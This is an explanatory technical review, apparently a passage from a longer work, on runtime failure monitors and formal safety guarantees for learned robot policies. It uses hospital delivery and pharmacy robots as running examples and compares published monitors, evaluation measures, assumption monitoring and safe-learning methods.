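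The correction is valid only if the true shift is no larger than the assumed ε. To test the method, Zhao and colleagues chose ε by comparing the forecast errors in runs from the old conditions with those in 500 runs from the new ones. They note that in practice ε is often not known exactly. A hospital with 500 suitable runs from the children's ward could calibrate on them directly. The correction is most useful when the hospital has few such runs or none, but then it has little evidence for its choice of ε.

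## How well do monitors detect the failures of learned manipulation policies?

Most monitors for learned robot arms predict whether the arm will fail at its task. They cannot forecast whether a robot will keep 0.5 m away from a person, for example, because they have neither a written rule nor a way to measure the distance.

Suppose the hospital's pharmacy has an arm that picks up vials and puts them in a rack. Its policy might be a diffusion policy, which starts from random movements and refines them over several steps. Or it might be a vision-language-action (VLA) model, which chooses movements based on camera images and an instruction in words. Many of these policies plan a short sequence of movements, called an action chunk, carry out some of it, and then plan again.

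### What the alarm leaves out

One VLA model can follow many instructions, and writing a formal property for each would take much more work than recording whether a run succeeded. Researchers therefore label runs as successes or failures and train a monitor on them to produce a failure score. Some monitors learn only from successful runs and treat departures from them as signs of failure. Both kinds of monitor raise an alarm when the score crosses a threshold, which researchers often set by conformal prediction on successful runs.

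An alarm based on a failure score does not identify what went wrong. A high score for the pharmacy arm might mean that it is about to drop a vial, has picked up the wrong one, or is stuck, and each needs a different response. With a temporal-logic formula, a monitor can check each part separately. Manganaris and colleagues give the example of a robot that must keep visiting two offices, eventually visit the break room, and never enter the conference room while it is occupied. If the robot enters the conference room at the wrong time, the monitor can report which requirement it broke.

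The labels also determine what the monitor treats as a failure. If the arm knocks over one vial and then racks another correctly, the run may count as a success, and the monitor will learn that such runs are normal. Stricter labels help only partly, because different failures can get the same label. In one task in *Progress Probes P^2* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026), an arm must put an open bag of coffee beans in a bin without spilling any. A run gets the same label whether the arm misses the bin or spills the beans.

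### Where the warning comes from

*Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) presents Sentinel, an influential early monitor for these policies. Sentinel combines two signals to detect both erratic behaviour and steady behaviour that does not solve the task.

To detect erratic behaviour, Sentinel compares successive plans. Suppose the pharmacy arm plans 16 movements, carries out 8, and plans again. The last 8 movements of the old plan and the first 8 of the new one cover the same moments, so they should roughly agree. But there may be several good ways to grasp a vial, so two single plans can differ harmlessly. Sentinel's method, STAC, therefore samples many versions of each plan and measures how much the two sets differ. A large difference suggests that the policy keeps changing its approach.

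STAC cannot detect an arm that keeps repeating the same useless movement. Sentinel therefore also uses a vision-language model to judge from camera images whether the arm is making progress. Agia and colleagues tested STAC and the vision-language model together on diffusion policies, with tasks that included closing a box in simulation and tucking in a chair with a real robot. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) also covers these tasks. Agia and colleagues acknowledge that their two categories of failure may not include every failure, and that Sentinel gives no formal guarantee of detecting a failure.

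Ajith, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *RoboMonitor*, also use a vision-language model, but they adapt it by first training its visual part on 25 hours of robot recordings without failure labels, then training the whole monitor on a few dozen labelled runs. The monitor reports the current phase of the task, such as "pick" or "place", and the probabilities of failure and completion. An operator can therefore see when something went wrong, but still not which rule the arm broke.

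FIPER, which Römer and colleagues introduced in 2025, combines two other signs of trouble: how unfamiliar the camera image is and how widely the policy's sampled movements vary at a given moment. The second measure differs from STAC, which compares plans from two different moments.

Another approach uses the policy's internal activations, the numbers its network computes while choosing a movement. SAFE, which Gu and colleagues also introduced in 2025, trains a small network to predict failure from these activations. Each training run has only one label, so SAFE treats every moment of a failed run as a failure, including a perfect grasp 10 s before the arm drops the vial.

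Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, use two training objectives that let a monitor learn when failures begin without labels for those moments. The first requires the monitor's highest score in a failed run to exceed its highest score in a successful run. The second finds the sharpest rise in a failed run's score and requires the average score to be higher after that rise than before it.

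Bhardwaj and colleagues use activations to estimate progress instead, and need only successful runs for training. Their probe estimates the fraction of the task remaining as a weighted sum of activations. If successful runs last 20 s on average, half the task should remain after 10 s. If the probe's estimate at that point is 0.8, the arm is behind by 0.3, and the monitor raises an alarm if this gap exceeds its threshold.

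All these signals concern the current situation or the policy's plans. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) also predicts the outcome of a proposed action. One network scores the current image for signs of failure. A second takes the image and the planned movements, predicts how the first network would represent the scene up to 10 steps later, and scores that prediction. ReAP raises an alarm if either score is too high. To check that the second network uses the planned movements, Liu and colleagues swapped them for movements from another run of the same task. Its accuracy, averaged over failed and successful runs, fell from 0.764 to 0.665.

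### Measuring detection

Five measures appear repeatedly in these studies:

- **Detection rate** is the fraction of failed runs in which the monitor raises an alarm.
- **False-alarm rate** is the fraction of successful runs in which it raises one.
- **Balanced accuracy** is the average of the detection rate and the fraction of successful runs without an alarm. Guessing gives about 0.5.
- **AUROC** is the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher score than a randomly chosen success. It requires no threshold, so it does not show how many false alarms a particular threshold would cause.
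- **Lead time** is how long before the start of the failure the alarm comes. It is negative if the alarm is late.

Balanced accuracy can be misleading because an alarm at any time before a failed run ends counts as a full success. Several of the studies use LIBERO-10, a set of ten simulated tasks such as turning on a stove and putting a pot on it. In Liu and colleagues' tests, failed runs lasted 535 steps, whereas successful runs ended when the robot finished. A timer that raised an alarm once a run had lasted longer than 95% of successful ones would detect every failure that continued to the time limit. Its balanced accuracy would be 0.975, higher than any monitor's score in their LIBERO-10 comparison, but its alarm might come long after the robot had failed.

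Their results include a similar case, in which they trained one version of SAFE in two ways. Training that treated every moment of a failed run as equally bad gave a balanced accuracy of 0.797, but the average alarm came 93% of the way through the run, counting missed failures as 100%. When the training target instead rose gradually during each failed run, the average alarm came at 64%, but balanced accuracy fell to 0.687.

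### Five monitors on the same runs

The most useful comparison also comes from Liu and colleagues, who applied several monitors to the same LIBERO-10 runs. In each run, one of two VLA policies, OpenVLA or π0, controlled the simulated arm. The test set contained 75 failed and 75 successful runs for OpenVLA, and 60 failed and 90 successful for π0. The false-alarm rates in the table are calculated from the reported detection counts and balanced accuracies. Lead time is a percentage of the run's length, averaged over detected failures only.

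| Policy and monitor | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Mean lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, FIPER | 68% | 7% | −49% |
| OpenVLA, SAFE (MLP version) | 49% | 12% | −5% |
| OpenVLA, SAFE (LSTM version) | 16% | 11% | +10% |
| OpenVLA, ReAP | 81% | 27% | +8% |
| π0, STAC | 94% | 78% | +8% |
| π0, FIPER | 85% | 12% | −18% |
| π0, SAFE (MLP version) | 84% | 11% | −2% |
| π0, SAFE (LSTM version) | 90% | 16% | −6% |
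| π0, ReAP | 78% | 5% | +5% |

STAC detected almost every π0 failure, but only because it raised an alarm in most runs, whether they failed or succeeded. It is only half of Sentinel, so this result does not show how the full system would perform. FIPER rarely raised false alarms with OpenVLA, but its alarms came on average almost half a run after the failure began. ReAP was the only monitor that usually detected failures, gave a positive average lead time with both policies, and kept false alarms below 30%, but it still interrupted more than a quarter of successful runs with OpenVLA. One reason is that its two networks have separate thresholds, so their false alarms can add up.

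The lead times are approximate because a vision-language model estimated when each failure began. An average lead of 8% is only about 43 steps in a 535-step run. Some alarms would have given less warning, and the average excludes failures that the monitor missed. Park and colleagues used a similar method and asked four people to check the estimated start times for 76 failed runs. The raters agreed with 91% of the estimates. In Park and colleagues' own LIBERO-10 tests, Hide-and-Seek's alarms came on average 2% to 8% of a run before the failure.

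Bhardwaj and colleagues show more clearly how early alarms come at a fixed false-alarm rate. They tested their probe on 600 simulated runs across six tasks, half of them failures. With false alarms in 5% of successful runs, it detected 64% of failures, but only 19% by the midpoint of the run. The average alarm came 60% of the way through. The LSTM version of SAFE did better, detecting 72% with an average alarm at 53%, but it had also learned from 300 failed runs, while the probe had learned only from successes.

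### Tests on real robots

Park and colleagues tested the Hide-and-Seek monitor on a real xArm 6 robot arm with the VLA policy π0.5. The arm performed eight tasks with cubes or kitchen objects, and 120 of the 320 runs failed without any deliberate disturbance. On tasks included in the monitor's training, balanced accuracy was 0.97 for both cubes and kitchen objects. On tasks left out of training, it was 0.91 for cubes and 0.97 for kitchen objects. These are the best real-robot results among the monitors discussed here, but each test set had only 36 or 40 runs. A balanced accuracy of 0.91 could also mean 91% detection with 9% false alarms, or 100% detection with 18% false alarms.

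ReAP monitored the policy π0.5 on a two-armed robot, with 40 test runs for each of three tasks. ReAP's balanced accuracy was 0.71 for folding cloth, 0.80 for picking up cubes and 0.90 for stacking plates. The alarms did not affect the robot, so Liu and colleagues could run other monitors on the same recordings. FIPER matched ReAP at picking up cubes but did little better than guessing at folding cloth, with a balanced accuracy of 0.51.

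Bhardwaj and colleagues tested Progress Probes on 120 runs of a Franka arm, with 10 failures and 10 successes for each of six tasks. They scored each moment separately and report an average AUROC of 0.78, the highest of any monitor in the test. However, the mean of the six task scores in their table is 0.72, below the 0.76 for the anomaly detector logpZO. For pouring coffee beans, the probe's AUROC was 0.26, much worse than guessing. It rose to 0.84 when they trained the probe without that task, which suggests that results from 20 runs per task are unstable.

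RoboMonitor is the only one of these systems whose alarms changed what the robot did in the main tests. In 40 trials with two real arms packing reels into a container, it detected 15 of 18 failures and triggered no unnecessary recoveries. In a simulated sorting task, it detected 11 of 12 failures, again with no false triggers in 40 trials. These are good results, but zero false triggers in 40 trials is compatible with a false-trigger rate of up to about 7% per trial, at 95% confidence.

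RoboMonitor did worse on a deliberately difficult set of 66 recorded runs, which included human operator errors and changes in the robot's control speed. Its average precision for failures, which summarises precision over all thresholds, was 46% after training on 52 labelled runs and 72% after training on 100. Gemini Robotics ER 2, a general model for robots released in July 2026, reached 33% with a few labelled examples in its prompt.

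### Why the scores do not form a ranking

These figures do not establish that Hide-and-Seek is better than ReAP, or that RoboMonitor is better than Progress Probes, because the robots and tasks differ. Folding cloth, for example, may be harder to monitor than moving cubes. RoboMonitor's detection rate also counts individual failures, while the Progress Probes figure counts failed runs.

The same monitor can get very different scores on the same benchmark. With OpenVLA on LIBERO-10, the MLP version of SAFE had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on familiar tasks in Park and colleagues' tests, but 0.69 in Liu and colleagues'. The training target probably explains much of this gap, since Liu and colleagues' figure rises to 0.80 with the simpler target. They also averaged over stricter alarm thresholds and used different runs.

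Monitors can also perform worse on new tasks. ReAP's balanced accuracy was 0.77 when Liu and colleagues trained it on all ten LIBERO-10 tasks, and 0.68 when they held three out of training. The drop can be largest for anomaly detectors. The score of one that Park and colleagues tested fell from 0.67 on familiar tasks to 0.51 on new ones. A hospital that adds a new kind of vial should therefore test the monitor again, even if the policy handles the vial well.

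### When failures are rare

Suppose the pharmacy arm fails in 1% of runs, and the monitor detects 95% of failures and raises a false alarm in 5% of good runs. Out of 10,000 runs, 100 fail and the monitor catches 95 of them. It also raises an alarm in 495 of the 9,900 good runs. Only 95 of the 590 alarms, or about 16%, correspond to actual failures.

In general, if a fraction p of runs fail, D is the detection rate and F is the false-alarm rate, the fraction of alarms that are real is

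pD / (pD + (1 − p)F)

The table keeps D at 95% and F at 5%, and changes only how often the arm fails.

| Runs that fail | Real alarms per 100,000 runs | False alarms per 100,000 runs | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47,500 | 2,500 | 95% |
| 20% | 19,000 | 4,000 | 83% |
| 1% | 950 | 4,950 | 16% |
| 0.1% | 95 | 4,995 | 2% |

The benchmarks are near the top of this table. In Park and colleagues' simulations, π0 failed in 16% of runs on LIBERO-10, and π0.5 failed in 60% on VLABench. Test sets can contain a larger share of failures than the policy normally produces. In Liu and colleagues' tests, π0 failed about 20% of the time, but failures made up 40% of the test set.

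At one threshold setting in those tests, ReAP raised an alarm in 51 of the 60 failed π0 runs and 3 of the 90 successful ones, so 94% of its alarms were correct. If only 1% of runs failed, and ReAP still raised alarms in the same proportions of failed and successful runs, about 20% of its alarms would be correct. For OpenVLA, the share of correct alarms would fall from 75% to 3%.

The monitor would still catch the same proportion of failures. Whether the extra alarms matter depends on what happens after each one. If the pharmacy arm makes 500 runs a day and fails in 1% of them, a 5% false-alarm rate means about 25 unnecessary alarms a day, alongside about five real ones. That may be acceptable if the arm only pauses and takes another picture. If a pharmacist has to come over each time, staff may start to ignore the alarms.

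For at least half of the alarms to be real at a 1% failure rate, the false-alarm rate would have to be below about 1%. Ninety good runs are too few to establish this, because even if none of them caused an alarm, the true rate could still be more than 3%. The hospital can collect good runs quickly, but failures take much longer. At a 1% failure rate, the arm would need about 30,000 runs to produce 300 failures, the number Bhardwaj and colleagues used to train SAFE. Monitors that learn only from successful runs don't need failures for training, but the hospital would still need real failures to measure how many the monitor detects.

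## How can a robot tell whether its safety proof still applies?

If engineers have proved that the delivery robot is safe under certain assumptions, they can monitor those assumptions instead of a failure score learned from past runs, which has no connection to any proof. This can give an earlier warning. A monitor for the hospital's rule reports nothing until a person comes within 1 m, but the robot's speed sensors can show, while the corridor is still empty, that a wet floor has made the brakes weaker than assumed in the proof.

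### Checking each step against the model

*ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) derives the necessary checks automatically from a proved model. Its main example is a water tank that must not overflow. Let x be the water level, m the maximum level, and f the flow into the tank, which is negative when the tank drains. The controller chooses a new f at least every ε seconds. It must choose f ≤ (m − x)/ε, so the tank cannot overflow before the next decision. Under this rule, the level provably stays between 0 and m forever.

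The real controller may break the rule, and the real tank may leak. The monitor therefore compares successive observations. Suppose the level was x, the controller commanded a flow f, and t seconds later the level is x⁺. This step fits the model if all of the following are true:

- −1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε, so the command was a permitted one.
- x⁺ = x + f·t, so the level changed as the command predicts.
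- 0 ≤ t ≤ ε, so the controller ran on time.
- x ≥ 0 and x⁺ ≥ 0.

Mitsch and Platzer prove that if the run started in a permitted state and every step has passed, the level is still safe. The conditions above can fail while the tank is half empty. Monitoring the level alone would be simpler, but an alarm at x > m comes after the tank has overflowed.

A theorem prover produces these conditions by trying to prove that the model can move from one observation to the next. It cannot finish the proof, because this is not true of every pair of observations, so the monitor has to check the arithmetic left unproved. The checks are small, with between 12 and 163 arithmetic and logical operators for the controllers of a water tank, a cruise control, a ground robot and a speed-limit system.

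ModelPlex uses three kinds of monitor:

- **The controller monitor** checks a command before it reaches the motors or valves.
- **The model monitor** checks, at the next observation, whether the physical system responded as the model predicts.
- **The prediction monitor** checks whether a command would remain safe if the physical system departed from the model by up to a stated amount.

In a simulation with a decision every 2 s, the controller monitor rejected a command at 4 s that could have overfilled the tank. From 12 s, Mitsch and Platzer added a small inflow that was not in the model. The model monitor detected it at 14 s, but the controller monitor could not, because every command was still permitted. The disturbance was small enough for the fallback action to keep the tank safe. A larger one might have caused an overflow within those 2 s, so the prediction monitor needs a limit on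 how wrong the model can be.

The delivery robot has the same problem with its brakes. If it brakes from 0.8 m/s at 1 m/s², its speed should be 0.70 m/s after 0.1 s. On the wet floor it is 0.76 m/s. Even if each reading could be wrong by 0.02 m/s, the speed fell by at most 0.08 m/s instead of 0.10, so the measurements contradict the model. The monitor detects this within 0.1 s of braking, but only because the robot braked, and the robot still needs about 0.72 m to stop. A short brake test at the start of each delivery would help, but it would not reveal a wet patch around the next corner.

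Sensors are never exact, so a monitor that required x⁺ to equal x + f·t would raise alarms constantly. Mitsch and Platzer therefore recommend including measurement error and disturbances in the model before proving it safe. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends the method to systems whose state sensors cannot fully measure. In *VeriPhy* (2018), Bohrer, Tan and colleagues generated verified executable code from such models and tested the resulting controller and monitors on ordinary robot hardware.

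The controller monitor needs only a controller's inputs and outputs, so it also works for neural networks. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) applies it to networks that drive a simulated car on a highway. The paper proves that a car obeying certain rules never hits another car in its lane, however long the trip. The proof assumes limits on both cars' speed, acceleration and braking, and on the controlled car's reaction time. The paper uses the derived conditions to restrict the networks' commands during a drive and to search the networks for unsafe commands beforehand.

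The search found many unsafe commands. Prebet and colleagues also found that the simulator used to train the networks did not match the written specification. A network can learn to drive well in such a simulator and still break the rules the proof depends on.

### Checking a certificate just ahead of the robot

ModelPlex starts from a finished proof, but a learned barrier certificate may not have one, because its conditions must hold in every relevant state and there may be too many states to check. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, check only the states that the system could reach soon. This can require far fewer checks. At 100 points per variable, covering a space with six variables takes 100⁶, or a trillion, points, while a single path through that space takes about 100.

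At each observation, the monitor computes a region containing every state that the system could reach within a short time, and checks that the certificate holds throughout it. If observations arrive every ε seconds and the robot needs h seconds to stop, the monitor must predict h + 2ε seconds ahead and finish each calculation in less than ε seconds. For a delivery robot that needs 0.8 s to stop and takes ten observations a second, the monitor must predict 1 s ahead and finish in less than 0.1 s.

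Henzinger and colleagues tested the method on a satellite rendezvous task and reported minimal overhead. The monitor does not need access to the controller, but the enclosure must contain everything the system might do. An enclosure calculated for a dry floor may be too small for a wet one.

### Finding the assumptions to monitor

An engineer may not know in advance which assumptions a robot needs. Seshia and colleagues proposed extracting them by analysing the robot itself, and Seshia (2019), in *Introspective Environment Modeling*, developed the idea. Given a robot, a description of its sensors and a property, the task is to find a condition on the surroundings that

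- guarantees the property,
- is quick to check during the run,
- fails early enough before a violation for the robot to respond, and
- is as weak as possible.

The assumption should be weak because a stronger one causes more unnecessary alarms. If nobody in the corridor moved, the delivery robot would not hit anyone, but almost every visitor would break that assumption. The robot needs 1 s and 0.48 m to respond and stop from 0.8 m/s. It can therefore stop before meeting a person who walks straight towards it from d metres away, as long as the person's speed in metres per second is below d − 0.48. At 3 m, the limit is about 2.5 m/s, so someone could jog towards the robot without breaking this weaker assumption.

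Seshia's example is a self-driving car travelling at 20 m/s beside a lane of slow traffic, where any car might pull out. The lanes are 3 m wide and the cars 2 m, so a car in the middle of the slow lane must move 1 m sideways to cause a collision. Seshia assumes the self-driving car can stop within 40 m and 2 s. The resulting assumption is that the nearest slow car moves sideways at less than 1 m/s and the next one at less than 0.5 m/s. Cars beyond the braking distance need no limit. The self-driving car rechecks the assumption at every sensor reading.

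However, a car that brakes steadily from 20 m/s and stops within 40 m takes 4 s to do so. In the extra time, an even slower sideways movement could cause a collision, so the limits should be lower. Seshia calls this kind of manual reasoning tedious, and it is also easy to get wrong.

For simple problems on a grid, an algorithm can treat the robot and its surroundings as opponents in a game and find every way the surroundings could force a violation. It then forbids as few moves as possible while blocking each of these routes at least T moves before the violation. In one example, a car had to keep another car in view while a third could block its view. With T = 1, the algorithm forbade three combined moves by the other two cars. Seshia acknowledges that the method scales poorly and relies on a highly simplified sensor model.

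Other researchers learn assumptions from simulated runs. *Mining Environment Assumptions for Cyber-Physical System Models* (2020) describes a method that proposes an assumption, searches for counterexamples and revises it, but warns that an assumption learned only from good runs may be too narrow. *Combining Genetic Programming and Model Checking to Generate Environment Assumptions* (Briand, Isasi Parache and colleagues, 2021) lets engineers choose between assumptions that are more certain to guarantee the property and ones that are more informative. On an industrial model, the learned assumptions were close enough to the engineers' own to be useful.

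### Confidence in each assumption

A monitor can check a flow command exactly, but it can only estimate whether the robot's true position is within the region that a proof covers. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, therefore use monitors that report a confidence, meaning an estimated probability that an assumption holds. Their method has three steps:

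1. Verify the system under explicit assumptions, and write down which combination of them is enough for safety.
2. Build a monitor for each assumption, and calibrate it on runs that show whether the assumption held.
3. Combine the confidences with a rule that suits the combination from step 1.

A monitor is calibrated if its confidence matches the observed frequency. For example, the assumption should hold at 80% of the moments when the monitor reports 0.8. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average mismatch:

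ECE = average of |P(assumption holds, given that the monitor reports M) − M|

Suppose the brake monitor reports 0.9 for 60% of the time and 0.5 for the other 40%. The brakes are good enough 85% of the time when it reports 0.9, and 60% of the time when it reports 0.5. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07.

To reduce this error, Ruchkin and colleagues use Platt scaling, which converts each confidence to log-odds, log(M/(1 − M)), and fits two constants that stretch and shift the result. But a calibrated monitor isn't necessarily useful. One that always reports the average frequency has an ECE of zero, yet it cannot distinguish a dry floor from a wet one. They therefore also measure AUROC, which shows how well the monitor separates safe cases from unsafe ones.

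### Combining the confidences

If safety requires two assumptions, the simplest rule is to multiply their confidences. A confidence of 0.9 in the brakes and 0.8 in the position estimate gives

0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72

This is correct if the confidences are accurate and the assumptions are independent. Without independence, the probability that both hold could be from 0.70 to 0.80.

A shared cause can make two assumptions of a safety proof tend to fail together. For example, a wet floor can weaken the brakes and also make the wheels slip, which spoils the position estimate. The probability that both assumptions hold is then higher than the product of their separate probabilities, so a robot that uses the product is more cautious than it needs to be. If the assumptions tend to fail at different times, the product is too high.

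The effect is the opposite when either of two assumptions is enough, as with redundant distance sensors, because a shared cause can disable both. Ruchkin and colleagues describe independence as a conservative assumption unless the failures share a cause. This is correct for redundant sensors but backwards for the product rule, where a shared cause makes independence conservative.

They also derive a limit on the error of the product. It requires three conditions:

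- The two assumptions are independent of each other once the combined confidence is known.
- Each monitor already contains all the information that the combined confidence gives about its assumption.
- Knowing the combined confidence does not make either monitor's output more variable.

Let e₁ and e₂ be the monitors' maximum calibration errors, meaning the largest mismatch at any reported confidence, and let V₁ and V₂ be the variances of their outputs. Unless the errors are very large, the limit is

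ECE of the product ≤ √(V₁V₂) + e₁ + e₂ + e₁e₂

With maximum errors of 0.05 and standard deviations of 0.2, this gives about 0.14.

### From assumptions to safety

The combined confidence estimates whether the assumptions hold, but the hospital wants to know whether the robot will be safe. Ruchkin and colleagues prove a second limit that connects the two:

ECE for safety ≤ model error + assumption error + monitor error

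Each term has a precise meaning:

- **Model error** is a bound on the probability that a real run is safe even though the model could not have produced it.
- **Assumption error** is a bound on the probability that a run of the model is safe even though it breaks the assumptions.
- **Monitor error** is the ECE of the combined confidence as an estimate of whether the assumptions hold.

Two of these errors count safe runs because the proof rules out unsafe runs in which the assumptions hold. The probability of safety can therefore differ from the probability that the assumptions hold only because some runs break the assumptions but stay safe. These runs make the robot safer than one would expect from the confidence, so the combined monitor's worst overestimate of safety is no larger than its worst overestimate of the assumptions.

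### An underwater vehicle and a mountain car

Ruchkin and colleagues tested the method on a simulated underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline and looks for cracks. A neural network steered the vehicle, which had to stay between 10 m and 50 m from the pipe for the next 30 s. One monitor estimated whether the vehicle's position and heading were within the region where verification had succeeded. A second monitor checked whether the last four observations were consistent with the motion and sensor models.

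In each of 194 runs, the vehicle approached the pipe and had to turn sharply. There was a 33% chance that a fin would stick and limit the vehicle's turning. The monitors made 3,880 predictions in total, all during the first 20 s of each run.

The second study consisted of 2,002 runs of a standard simulated task in which a weak car has to build up speed in a valley to climb a hill. A run counted as safe if the car reached the top within 110 steps. The proof assumed the gentler of two possible slopes and a suitable combination of starting position and sensor noise. The table shows how well each method predicted safety.

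| Method | Vehicle, AUROC | Vehicle, ECE | Car, AUROC | Car, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State monitor alone | 0.80 | 0.11 | 0.70 | 0.29 |
| Model monitor alone | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.24 |
| Product | 0.82 | 0.11 | 0.78 | 0.13 |
| Weighted average | 0.81 | 0.19 | 0.74 | 0.22 |
| Logistic regression | 0.83 | 0.08 | 0.76 | 0.13 |
| Bayesian combination | 0.92 | 0.14 | 0.76 | 0.33 |

For the vehicle, the product was only slightly better than the state monitor alone. The improvement was larger for the car, where neither monitor was good by itself. The product also roughly halved the calibration error for the car.

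The Bayesian combination was by far the best at ranking the vehicle's outcomes, but not at estimating their probabilities. Unlike the product, it learned from joint data, which record both monitors and both assumptions at the same moments, and it updated its estimate as a run continued. These advantages did not help for the car, where the product had a higher AUROC and a much lower ECE. The vehicle results are also less certain than they would be with 3,880 independent predictions, because predictions from the same run are closely related.

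The limit on the product's error was too loose to be informative in either study. The measured maximum calibration errors gave a limit of at least 0.86 for the vehicle and at least 0.53 for the car, while the product's actual errors in estimating whether the assumptions held were 0.11 and 0.09.

Overconfidence is a more practical concern. In the worst confidence band, the product overestimated the frequency of safe outcomes by 18 percentage points in both studies. Ruchkin and colleagues recalibrated the monitors to penalise overconfidence more heavily. This removed the overestimates for the vehicle but raised its ECE from 0.11 to 0.31, and it hardly changed the worst overestimate for the car. The researchers suggest using the combined confidence as an early warning instead of a final verdict on safety.

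### Broken assumptions and missing ones

A robot can stay safe even when the assumptions behind its proof fail. When they failed, the vehicle stayed safe 6% of the time and the car 18% of the time. The monitors predicted safety well partly because the researchers had chosen tasks in which a stuck fin or a steeper hill usually led to failure.

The figure would probably be very different in a hospital. Suppose the robot passes 1,000 people on wet floors and avoids touching 990 of them, mostly because they keep out of its way. The brake assumption fails every time, yet the robot is safe in 99% of the encounters. The assumption error could then be as high as 0.99, and the limit on the ECE for safety would guarantee almost nothing. The monitor would still correctly report that the proof does not apply, but its confidence would be a poor guide to the risk of a collision.

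The more dangerous mistake is to conclude that the robot is safe because every monitored assumption holds. If no monitor checks whether the perception network detects people, the combined confidence can stay high while the robot drives towards a patient the network has missed.

Published proofs often leave out assumptions of this kind. In *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025) surveyed 104 papers on control, verification and run-time assurance, collected 423 assumptions from them, and labelled these by subject. Modelling accounted for 54% of the labels, and sensing and perception together for only 8.5%. Explicit assumptions about neural networks were also rare. Li and colleagues conclude that many analyses rely on an unstated assumption that sensing is accurate.

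Some assumptions cannot be monitored even when they are written down. One paper in the survey assumes that at most k of any m successive measurements are missing, which a simple counter can check. The delivery robot could count missing distance readings in the same way, but to count wrong ones it would need another source of information about where people are.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), a research agenda, proposes using large general-purpose AI models to help turn requirements, counterexamples and verification results into candidate monitors. Such an AI model might help the engineers find an assumption they had overlooked. They could then prove that the longer list of assumptions is sufficient for their model of the ward, but the proof would not show that their model includes everything in the real ward that could cause a collision.

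## What happens to a guarantee when the robot keeps learning?

A proof applies to the robot as it was when engineers wrote the proof, but a robot that learns in use can later change in two ways. Training can update its policy, which determines what the robot tries to do, as when the manufacturer sends the delivery robot a new navigation network. Measurements can also update the model behind the guarantee. For instance, if they change the deceleration that engineers expect from the brakes, they also change which actions count as safe.

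### Guarantees that survive a new policy

Some guarantees apply only to particular network weights. The corridor analysis, for example, relied on the steering command staying within 0.01 of −0.5x. After retraining, the network might steer half as hard or drift to one side, and engineers would have to repeat the analysis.

A guarantee avoids this problem if it covers an override instead of the policy. Suppose the delivery robot is approaching a closed door and can always brake at 1 m/s² or more. Ignoring reaction time, it can stop before the door under the same condition as the car at the stop sign:

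v² ≤ 2 × (1 m/s²) × (distance to the door)

The states that meet this condition form a safe set, which the robot can always stay inside by acting correctly. The override lets the policy choose any speed while the robot is inside the set, and it applies the brakes whenever the robot reaches the edge. This argument depends on the brakes, the speed and the distance, but not on the policy, so it holds even if the policy chooses speeds at random or changes when the robot is halfway down the corridor. It does not show that the robot will complete any deliveries.

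### Learning the model while flying

Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017), in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, combined such an override with a model that the robot revises from its own measurements. They split the robot's motion into a part that engineers know and a disturbance d(x), which stands for everything the known part leaves out. For a quadrotor, a small helicopter with four rotors, their model was

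vertical acceleration = k·u + g + k₀ + d(x)

Here x is the altitude and vertical speed, u is the thrust command from 0 to 1, and g is gravity, −9.8 m/s². The researchers found the constants k and k₀ by running the motors with the aircraft on a scale. The aircraft had to stay between the floor and a ceiling at 2.8 m. The method works as follows:

1. Subtract the acceleration that the known part predicts from the measured one. The difference is a measurement of d(x).
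2. Fit a Gaussian process to these measurements. This statistical method assumes that similar states have similar disturbances, and gives an estimate and a standard deviation for every state. The standard deviation is larger where there are few data.
3. Bound the disturbance at each state by the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations, a 95% interval.
4. Calculate V(x), the smallest distance to the floor or ceiling that the aircraft would ever reach from state x if it flew as safely as possible and the disturbance always took the worst value within its bound. The safe set contains every state where V(x) is zero or more.
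5. Let the learned controller fly while V(x) is positive. When V(x) reaches zero, apply the safe action, which raises V as fast as possible against the worst disturbance.
6. Return to step 1 with the new data.

A wider bound gives a smaller safe set. If the delivery robot travels at 0.8 m/s and decelerates at 1 ± 0.2 m/s², it must start braking 0.40 m from the door. If the uncertainty rises to ± 0.6 m/s², that distance becomes 0.80 m. A bound that is too wide leaves the policy little room to learn, but narrowing it too far may exclude the real disturbance.

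The 95% applies to each state separately. The probability that the bound is correct at every state on a flight path is lower, so the figure is not a 95% guarantee of a safe flight.

Step 4 uses Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, which treats the controller and the disturbance as opponents in a game. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) reports that the method can handle general nonlinear motion and safe sets of any shape, but that the computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

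### Detecting a wrong bound

Recalculating the safe set took about 2 s in the flights, which is long enough for a quadrotor to hit the floor. Between recalculations, Fisac and colleagues therefore check whether the bound in use is still plausible. They calculate a confidence

λ(x) = P(d(x) lies within the bound in use, given all measurements so far)

Immediately after a recalculation, λ is 95% everywhere. If new measurements contradict the bound, λ falls. If it drops below a chosen threshold, the aircraft takes the safe action, even when it is well inside the safe set. Because λ measures confidence in only one assumption, the method doesn't need to combine confidences as Ruchkin and colleagues do.

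Suppose the delivery robot's expected deceleration is 1.00 m/s² with a standard deviation of 0.10, so the bound runs from about 0.80 to 1.20. The table shows how λ changes as brake measurements on a damp floor lower the estimate. The standard deviation stays fixed, a simplification Fisac and colleagues also made.

| Updated estimate (m/s²) | Confidence in the old bound |
|---|---|
| 1.00 | 95% |
| 0.95 | 92% |
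| 0.90 | 83% |
| 0.85 | 68% |
| 0.80 | 48% |

With a threshold of 80%, the robot would brake once the estimate fell to about 0.89 m/s². A threshold close to 95% would make it brake after minor deviations.

This check uses only the robot's current state. It guarantees that, with probability at least λ, the safe action will keep V from falling at this moment, but it guarantees nothing about the next second.

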